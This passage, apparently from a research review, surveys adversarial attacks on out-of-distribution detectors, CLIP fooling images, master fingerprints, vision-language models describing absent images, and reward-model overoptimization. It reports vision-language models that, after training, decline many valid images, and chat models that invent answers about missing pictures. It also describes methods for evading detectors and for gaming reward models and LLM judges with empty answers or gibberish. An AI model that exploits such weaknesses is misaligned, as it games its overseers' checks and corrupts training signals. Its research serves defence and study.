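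The ALOE paper reported an AUROC improvement of 58.4% on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues objected in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) that its tests had used changes of only 1/255. They retrained ALOE for changes of up to 8/255 and tested it and other detectors at that strength. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, averaged over eight sets of outliers except perhaps for ATOM, which they tested in a separate comparison.

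| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ALOE gained modest resistance to attack but became much worse at ordinary detection, whereas ATOM kept its ordinary detection ability but lost nearly all of it under attack. The last column reports a harsh test, since pushing both groups towards each other effectively doubles the allowed change.

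ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, takes features from an adversarially trained classifier and trains a separate network, the discriminator, to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar examples are real outliers, which are also attacked during training, and the output of a generator trained to fool the discriminator. ATD did much better than the other methods, even though its attack used 100 steps and most of theirs used ten. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.877 without an attack and 0.553 when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked.

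An attack used to evaluate a detector also has to target the detector's score. OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 0.813 against attacks designed to change the classifier's label, but 0.544 against attacks on the detector's score. OSAD's original evaluation used only attacks on the label.

Adversarial training is still used to defend detectors against these inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that training on one kind of attack, Jitter, also helped against other kinds.

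### Certificates and what they leave out

A certificate gives a bound that no perturbation can exceed, so there is no need to search for the worst one. Interval bound propagation computes this bound by passing ranges of values through the network. If a unit computes 2a − 3b and both inputs can change by at most 0.1, its output can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Applying a ReLU to the ends of a range gives the ends of the new range, so the calculation can continue to the logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1 within the final ranges, the confidence of a ten-class classifier cannot exceed 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%.

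Bitterwolf and colleagues applied this to outliers in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Their method, GOOD, is unrelated to the 2025 outlier generator of the same name. ACET lowers the highest confidence that a search finds near an outlier, whereas GOOD lowers an upper bound on confidence throughout that region. The bound is often loose because the calculation treats ranges as independent. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, the calculation gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Training has to keep the ranges narrow, which can reduce the accuracy of the classifier, which uses the same weights.

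ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein introduced in 2022, avoids this cost by separating the two tasks. A certified network estimates q(x), the probability that the input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier supplies the softmax probabilities pₖ(x). With K classes, the combined output has the same form as in Meinke and Hein's earlier model:

q(x)pₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/K

For a given image, this multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. If the certificate shows that q cannot exceed 0.05 near an outlier, then with ten classes the confidence cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.95/10, or 14.5%, whatever the classifier outputs. The tradeoff is that a network with tight bounds may be worse at telling familiar images from outliers.

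Both certificates cover only small pixel changes around a particular input. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes searches over other changes, including affine changes such as rotation and rescaling. GOOD, ACET and CEDA were significantly vulnerable to affine changes, and each of the ten strong detectors tested did notably worse under more than one kind of search. These results don't contradict GOOD's certificate, because a rotated image can differ from the original by far more than ε in many pixels.

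A detector can keep false alarms within a certified limit and still miss most outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents WARDEN, a detector with a certified limit on how often it rejects familiar inputs. In a stress test, the researchers moved each outlier's features towards those of its nearest familiar neighbour. WARDEN caught 61.5% of the outliers at first, 4.1% when the features had moved halfway, and 0.4% when they had moved three quarters of the way. False alarms stayed within the certified limit, falling from 5.8% to 4.5%. The attack edits features directly, so it doesn't show that images with those features exist.

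### Smoothing and consistency in 2026

Stoica and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that the standard scores still fail under attack. Using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they changed outliers by up to 8/255 to raise the scores the detectors gave them. The AUROC was 0.038 for MSP, 0.032 for energy and 0.056 for ODIN, and each detector accepted more than 99.9% of the outliers at the usual threshold.

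Their defence, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and computes an existing detection score for each. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little, because they expect scores to be less stable for outliers. The noise strength sets the balance between ordinary detection and resistance to attack, as these CIFAR-10 results show.

| Noise strength | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers changed by up to 8/255 |
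|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1 and describe the loss in ordinary detection as minimal, but that choice raises FPR95 without an attack from 32% to 46%, and detection under the strongest attack is only slightly better than chance. The attack also followed the gradient of the underlying score instead of the gradient of ROSS itself. They tried an attack aimed at ROSS, which was weaker, but they tested it only with five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255. Their ImageNet results, from a ResNet-50, do not include attacks.

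*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines a related score on perturbed familiar images. The score is based on whether the classifier's decision survives mild changes to the input. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones was 0.73 for this score and 0.023 for MSP. On unattacked images of house numbers, the consistency score did worse than energy, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.889. The paper does not claim that the score is robust against attackers who know about it.

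### Whether the detector moves the problem to a second function

MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and OpenMax all depend on the image only through its features φ(x), so, like a retrained last layer, they cannot separate an unrecognizable image from a photograph with the same features. Model metamers made from late layers show that a search can find unrecognizable images whose features nearly match those of a photograph.

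The Mahalanobis score can still catch images made without regard to the network features it measures. Borji tested it in 2026 on heavily altered photographs that keep their original label. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary images, the Mahalanobis score flagged all of the altered images, while MSP and energy flagged none. With a small vision transformer, however, the Mahalanobis score caught only 43% to 50%.

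Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's loss:

L(x′, y) + λ · d(x′)

where L is the classifier's error on the original label y and d is the distance of the features from the nearest class. With λ at 0.001, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The network still gave every image its original label, and the images stayed just as far from the photographs, at a norm of about 12. A second detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none of them, so an attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. The same attack worked on an adversarially trained network.

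A detector with its own weights, such as ATD's discriminator or the certified part of ProoD, may not make the same mistakes as the classifier. But it is also a learned function, so a search can raise both its score and the classifier's confidence. ProoD's certificate limits that search only near inputs where the bound is low, and someone making a fooling image can start from any input.

Bendale and Boult hoped that images that pass the detector would be recognizable, which would have solved the problem. Rozsa's altered noise is clear evidence that this is not true for OpenMax. It is less certain for the Mahalanobis score, because Borji's pilot with five people used images made without the extra term. That term pulls the features back towards those of real photographs, which might have made some of the objects visible again.

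## Fooling images for models that match images with text

The classifiers and detectors described so far mostly work with a fixed list of classes. CLIP's users write their own labels. One of its two networks turns an image x into a vector g(x), and the other turns a caption c into a vector f(c) of the same length. The score for the pair is their cosine similarity:

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

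The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify an image, a user writes one caption per label, such as "a photo of a baseball", and picks the label whose caption is most similar to the image.

An open list of captions could make fooling harder. A meaningless image may have a low similarity to every caption, and a user can reject it or add a caption that describes it. But turning similarities into probabilities requires a softmax over a chosen list, which divides all the probability among those captions even if none fits the image.

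In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared a picture of random noise with the titles of ten famous paintings. The noise had similarities of 0.12 to 0.18 with the titles, well below the 0.27 to 0.33 between the real paintings and their own titles. The released CLIP models multiply similarities by about 100 before softmax, so a softmax over the ten titles labels the noise "Mona Lisa" with about 78% confidence. Adding the caption "Random noise image", which has a similarity of 0.28 with the noise, reduces that confidence to less than 0.01%.

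### One image for many captions

Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that CLIP would match to many unrelated captions better than it matches real pictures of those things. They call the results CLIPMasterPrints. The search minimizes

L(x) = −minₖ s(x, cₖ)

so each step improves the caption that currently has the lowest similarity. An average would be easier to satisfy, because an excellent match with a few captions could make up for poor matches with the rest.

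Three search methods produced the fooling images. The first starts from a random image and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps. The second uses an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, and needs no access to CLIP's weights. CMA-ES adjusts the 7,056 numbers that the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns into a picture. It tries about 31 candidates per round for 18,000 rounds and learns which numbers work well together. The third method starts from an existing picture and follows the gradient, changing each pixel value by at most 15 brightness levels out of 256.

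The table shows results for the ten painting titles and for separate images optimized for 25 random ImageNet classes. The last two columns give the share of ImageNet photographs that had a lower similarity to their own class name than the optimized image did.

| Search | Similarity to the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
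| Gradient, from a random image | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Evolution through a decoder | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 74.0% |
| Gradient, from an existing picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 88.6% |

The first two methods produced unrecognizable images. The third left a recognizable picture with visible artifacts, which is closer to an adversarial example, but it worked poorly when the changes were limited to 10 levels or fewer.

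These images are most damaging in image search, where the model ranks images by how well they match a caption. One such image in a database could be the top result for many searches. In classification, the model compares captions for a single image, so an image that matches all of them almost equally gets a low-confidence prediction. A softmax over the ten titles gives the first image in the table a probability of at most about 18% for any painting. If the list contains only "Mona Lisa" and "Random noise image", the same image gets almost 100% for "Mona Lisa", even though it looks like noise. Adding a caption for noise therefore identifies ordinary noise but not noise optimized for another caption.

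The last column of the table shows that the effect extends to captions the search never used. Freiberger and colleagues suspected this was because many ImageNet classes are related. They optimized images for half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", then tested the other half. With a few exceptions, the unused terms scored only slightly lower. An image optimized for all 1,000 ImageNet classes still scored at least as high as most of the photographs.

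### The gap between image and text vectors

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors. Because of this gap, even a well-matched photograph and caption typically have a similarity of only about 0.3. An image unlike any photograph may have a vector closer to the caption vectors.

If ten caption vectors are all at right angles to one another, a vector pointing equally towards all ten has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each. Real paintings have about the same similarity to their own titles, so one vector could match ten unrelated captions about as well as ten paintings match theirs. The similarities of 0.54 mean that the real caption vectors point partly in a common direction, which makes it even easier to match them all.

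To test the explanation, the researchers moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other by a quarter of the distance between their averages. The images they had already made then outscored only 1% to 3% of photographs in the targeted classes. New images optimized against the altered model outscored 63.2% of the photographs with the first method, 38.6% with the second and 44.6% with the third. The drop supports the idea that the gap contributes to the problem. Freiberger and colleagues call the change an effective countermeasure, but this seems overstated because one new image can still outscore most photographs from 25 classes.

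They also retrained CLIP to match noise and fooling images with a special label, much like a rubbish class. This lowered the scores of the old fooling images, but new ones scored about as well as ordinary photographs. A separate network trained to detect images made with the third method was 99.0% accurate, but they did not report searching for images that fool both that network and CLIP. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also match images with text, were vulnerable too.

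### Master fingerprints

The evolutionary method and the name come from earlier work on fingerprints. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for a single fingerprint that would match those of many different people. Phone sensors are small and record only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and accepts a new one if it matches any of them.

Bontrager and colleagues trained a generator to turn 100 numbers into a partial fingerprint. They then used CMA-ES to adjust those numbers so that a commercial fingerprint matcher would match the result to as many people as possible. The dataset had 12 partial prints for each of 720 people, and they set aside half of the people for testing.

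The best image matched 22.5% of the test subjects when the matcher was set to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of prints from different fingers. An ordinary print would match about 1.2% if the 12 comparisons per person were independent. At a looser setting of 1%, the best image matched 76.7%, compared with about 11% for an ordinary print under the same assumption. At a stricter setting of 0.01%, the attack matched only 1.1% of people. Prints evolved against this matcher also worked to some extent on two others.

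Unlike most CLIPMasterPrints, these images look like real fingerprints, though some are distorted. Fingerprint software found about 20 of the usual ridge endings and forks in each, but none in random noise. The generator learned only from fingerprints, so it acts as a strong natural-image prior, whereas Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce many kinds of picture, including meaningless ones. A master fingerprint is not a fooling image in the strict sense, because a person would recognize it as a fingerprint but could not tell whose it was. Like a CLIPMasterPrint, though, it exploits a matching rule loose enough for one input to satisfy many targets.

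### Chat models with missing images

A chat model that accepts pictures usually passes them through an image encoder and gives the resulting vectors to a language model along with the user's question. Because the language model answers in free text, it doesn't have to choose a label and can reply that the picture is blank or missing.

Models often answer questions about images that are missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Later models did worse than GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered 34.3% of such questions and GPT-5.2 answered 88.8%. OpenAI partly blames prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model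 decline. With more lenient requirements, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%, but this was well above GPT-5.1's 34.1%, so the prompts explain only part of the increase.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing picture without expressing doubt. Every frontier model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. When asked about a missing photograph of a celestial object, three models described Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

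Instructions that mention an image make the problem worse. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to 90–100%. They also falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model named diseases more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. Because the prompt mentioned an attachment, this test shows what happens when an upload fails unnoticed, not how often a model would invent a disease without such a cue.

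The proprietary models in these tests date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors. Some newer open models still have the problem. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three of four open models declined none of the 1,300 questions about missing images. The fourth, Gemma 4, declined 593 of the 600 questions about consistency and spatial relations, but only 21 of the 700 about counting.

### Answers driven by the question

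A mirage, which is a confident answer about a missing picture, can come only from the text because there are no pixels. It is a different failure from a fooling image, whose label depends on a particular arrangement of pixels. For example, when Freiberger and colleagues blurred one patch of a CLIPMasterPrint, its similarity to the target captions fell by 0.1 to 0.2.

Models can also answer questions about images correctly from the text alone, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the image. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was 61.5% accurate with the images and about 44% accurate without them. Guessing among five options would give 20%. They also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On questions held back from its training, it beat both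 the frontier models and the average radiologist.

When a picture is present, it is harder to tell whether a model used it or guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. The paper acknowledges that this test is imperfect, because a model might use the picture and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) tested two older models on images of random Gaussian noise, using questions whose correct answer was "no". The models answered correctly 69% and 72% of the time. The paper also found that they directed almost no attention to the image while writing, which suggests that the wrong answers came mainly from the questions.

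None of these tests optimized an image to mislead a chat model. To find a fooling image in the strict sense, a researcher could ask a neutral question, such as "What is in this picture?", and search for a meaningless image that produces a confident, specific answer. If a blank image or different noise doesn't produce the same answer, the original image's pixels caused it.

### Training chat models to decline

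Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has an average loss only

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

higher than the best model that uses it. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is the uncertainty once the image V is also known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the question alone gives no clue, ignoring the image costs 0.69. If the question alone points to the right answer 90% of the time, the cost drops to 0.33. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a confident answer to one. This is the coverage account of fooling images applied to chat models.

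Ahmed and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on different mixtures of examples. For blank and wrong images, the correct response was to decline to answer. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model counted as mirages, and the share of valid images for which the fine-tuned model wrongly declined to answer.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image declined |
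|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on blank images taught the model to decline blank images and almost nothing else, just as a rubbish class often works only for the kinds of rubbish it contains. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not solve the problem either. Training on all the kinds of example worked best, but the model then declined more than a fifth of the valid images.

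A fuller version of the method reduced mirages in all ten open models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The model with the lowest rate also declined 44% of valid images. Comparison with human labels suggests that the judge overcounts mirages, so the true rates are probably lower before and after training.

Telling the released Qwen model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Telling it to abstain when the image did not support the question lowered the rate to 7.0%, but the model then failed to answer 38.0% of questions about valid images.

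## Optimizing against a learned score as a model of proxy overoptimization

Developers also train chat models to maximize a learned score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Proxy overoptimization happens when this training pushes the score so high that the quality it was meant to measure levels off or declines.

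The search for a fooling image is a small version of the same process. Suppose someone wants a picture of a lion and has a classifier that gives high "lion" scores to photographs of lions. They use the score as a proxy for whether a picture shows a lion. A search maximizes the score and returns a picture that the classifier labels "lion" with 99% confidence, but the picture contains no lion. With a reward model, the search is over answers instead of pictures, and the score is a proxy for whether an answer is good.

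The comparison holds only if the score is learned from examples and is therefore reliable mainly for inputs like them. The search must also go beyond those examples and be able to reach inputs there that the score gets wrong. A reward model might give a very high score to some string of random characters, but this does no harm if the language model being trained never produces that string.

Goodfellow's lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016) gave an early statement of the general problem. It describes a "universal engineering machine" that invents things by finding the input with the best predicted performance. For example, a network could learn to predict a car's speed from its design, and gradient ascent on the design would then look for a faster car. Goodfellow concluded that inputs outside the training domain are a bottleneck for the whole approach.

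### Selecting candidates by a noisy score

Selecting by an imperfect score is disappointing even when nothing strange happens. Let V be a candidate's true value, X the error, and U = V + X the score. If V and X are independent and both have a standard normal distribution, a candidate with score s has an average true value of

E[V | U = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = s/2

The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 4.6, so its true value averages half that, about 2.3. Choosing by true value would have given about 3.2. Candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

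This changes if large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases. They proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

With a high enough threshold t, selection returns candidates no better than average, because nearly all of them passed through an extreme error.

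As a simplified example, suppose the true value of candidates follows a standard normal distribution and the score equals the true value, except that one candidate in 1,000 gets an extra 100 points by mistake.

| Minimum score | Average true value of those selected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

Few candidates deserve a score above 4, so the mistakes outnumber them by about 30 to 1.

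If the true value V has no upper limit and the score's error is light-tailed and independent of V, stronger selection keeps improving the result. This can fail if the error depends on V. Suppose that V is standard normal and that the score is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Although the noise is zero on average, very high scores come almost entirely from candidates whose true value is at most 1.

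Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score random text and text from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense, but the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find more.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

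Asking people about every answer while a model trains would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

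They optimized the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the language model, or policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far the optimized policy π has moved from the initial policy π₀, they used the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimized policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

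best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 answers to choose from. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so the computation that best-of-n requires limits the damage. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

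Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. As the proxy grew, β decreased smoothly for both methods, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n example, halving β would double the peak's height and distance. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization and peaked at almost the same distance.

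The s/2 calculation predicts that value always rises with the score, so it cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This matches the coverage account of fooling images. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is also a learned network, so the curves do not measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

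Some newer methods train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. The theoretical paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the initial policy as separate budgets, because the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data.

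### Designing objects from a fixed set of experiments

Goodfellow's engineering machine is now the subject of a research field called offline model-based optimization. The researcher has a fixed set of past designs with measured results and cannot run new experiments during the search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, note that it is easy to find a design that "fools" the learned model into predicting a high value.

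Their remedy trains the model f to give low predictions where a search is likely to go. It minimizes

½ E[(f(x) − y)²] + α(E[f(x′)] − E[f(x)])

where x is a past design, y is its measured result, and x′ is the design reached by 50 steps of gradient ascent from x. The first term is ordinary training. The second lowers predictions for the designs that the search finds and raises them for real ones. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly where the model has learned to be cautious. Under several assumptions, the average prediction for such designs is no higher than their average true value if α is large enough. ACET uses a similar inner search to lower a classifier's confidence near noise images.

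Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including the design of superconducting materials, robot bodies and DNA sequences. Its average normalized score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method. When the task was to design a four-legged robot, ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.293, below the 0.565 of the best design in the data. The search had made the robot worse while its predicted performance improved.

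Ordinary gradient ascent was not always harmful. On a task with DNA sequences of length 8, it scored 0.977, while the conservative model scored 0.945. There are only 65,536 such sequences, which may leave little room for fooling designs. The scoring was also lenient. Each method submitted 128 designs and the reported score was for the best one, so a method could do well even if most of its designs were fooling ones.

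### High scores for empty answers and gibberish

Many developers now use a language model as a judge, either to compare chat models or to supply the reward in training. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, its length-corrected win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The successful answer caused the judge to misread the layout of the judging prompt, so it exploited the judging procedure more than a flaw in how the judge assessed quality.

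Judges can also approve answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write answers of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with no reasoning, and the judge kept rewarding them even though it had the correct answer for comparison. The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on other judges. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%.

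Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, studied how often such answers emerge on their own during training. In the version accepted for a 2026 conference, they trained a small policy on mathematics problems ten times with the same 30-billion-parameter judge. Five of the runs collapsed, meaning that the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers. Across these and similar runs on a second set of problems, 88% of the wrongly approved answers were empty. A policy 14 times larger still exploited the judge in all three runs, but less often, probably because it could solve more of the problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents in small simulated worlds, similarly concludes that exploiting a proxy reward is not just a result of particular training choices.

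The closest counterpart to a fooling image is meaningless text that gets a high reward. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for such text using reinforcement learning, with access only to the reward models' scores. The table gives the average scores from two reward models, one of which ranked first on a standard benchmark.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
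|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

As with images, optimized nonsense gets high scores and random nonsense does not. The high scores can also depend on the whole arrangement. In one test, the complete gibberish scored above 30, but only about 7 after the researchers cut off its last eighth. The light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues saw in random text are therefore limited reassurance, though the two groups tested different reward models.

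### Comparing remedies for images and rewards

The usual safeguard in training is a KL penalty, which changes the goal to

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β now sets the weight of the penalty. It has the same form as activation maximization with a natural-image prior, a score minus a penalty for unlikely results. The best policy under this goal gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β)

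so an improbable answer needs a very large reward to become common. The nonsense that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. If β is 0.1, it would need a reward about 134 points above normal, and its actual advantage was 1.9. But if the initial policy gives an empty answer once in 10,000 attempts, an advantage of about 0.92 is enough. A KL penalty is therefore good at excluding gibberish but does much less against bad answers that the policy already gives occasionally.

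Image priors can make the resulting picture more recognizable, but Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. It can fail completely if the reward has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero, by very rarely producing extremely overrated answers.

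Retraining a reward model on its failures resembles adding a rubbish class and has similar strengths and weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answer openings with no content, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. The judges trained on this data accepted few or none of the ten near-empty answers, which the data did not include, and one of them agreed with people about as well as before. Li and colleagues later used other models to search for new strings and tested them on a published version of this judge. At least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset.

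Their own retraining gave mixed results. For the judge Omni-Judge, it reduced wrong approvals from 99% to 0% on the strings used in training, but on strings found with other families of models the rate went from 30% to 32%. Balancing the training examples across nine kinds of string lowered the rate on those other strings to 10%. With the judge from the reinforcement learning experiment, even the simple version worked well, and none of ten new runs collapsed. The judge also almost stopped approving empty answers, a weakness the policy had discovered by itself.

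Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for failures by training a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly. For three leading reward models, human raters confirmed that the model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of the resulting pairs. The researchers then trained new reward models with about 1,000 such answers marked as inferior, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

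In tests with real preference data, chat models trained against the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In a test with a gold model, however, peak quality was only slightly higher. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Using many more adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The search misses any error that both reward models share, and it covers only text that a language model would write, which excludes gibberish like that of 2026.

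Other remedies resemble OOD detection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the policy's typical ones during best-of-n sampling. Disagreement between reward models could serve the same purpose, but Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with quality was −0.70 for answers from their attack and only −0.05 for ordinary answers, so it is a useful warning mainly when an answer is already far from normal.

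### Where the analogy breaks down

A search for a fooling image needs to succeed only once. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that must answer many questions, so an exploit has a large effect on the average reward only if the policy can use it often. An answer that gains 26 points but appears once in 1,000 attempts adds 0.026 points to the average. Training therefore favours exploits that work for almost any question, such as empty answers. Best-of-n is closer to the image search because it selects individual outputs and leaves the policy unchanged.

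These differences make it hard to compare methods by how far they move from the starting point. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changes to weights, selection among outputs and changes to prompts, and shows that distance alone is not enough to rank their vulnerability. The result also depends on where the scoring error is.

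Overoptimized answers also often remain readable and useful. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal duration, many of its answers were still good, with small faults such as too much formatting. By the stricter of two standards, only 1% to 3% of these answers counted as successful attacks. A fooling image shows nothing of the object it is classified as, whereas an overoptimized answer may be only slightly too long or too flattering. People may also miss such faults or prefer the faulty answer, but anyone can see that a picture of static contains no lion.

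Finally, a search for a fooling image usually faces a fixed classifier, while developers can update a reward model during training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

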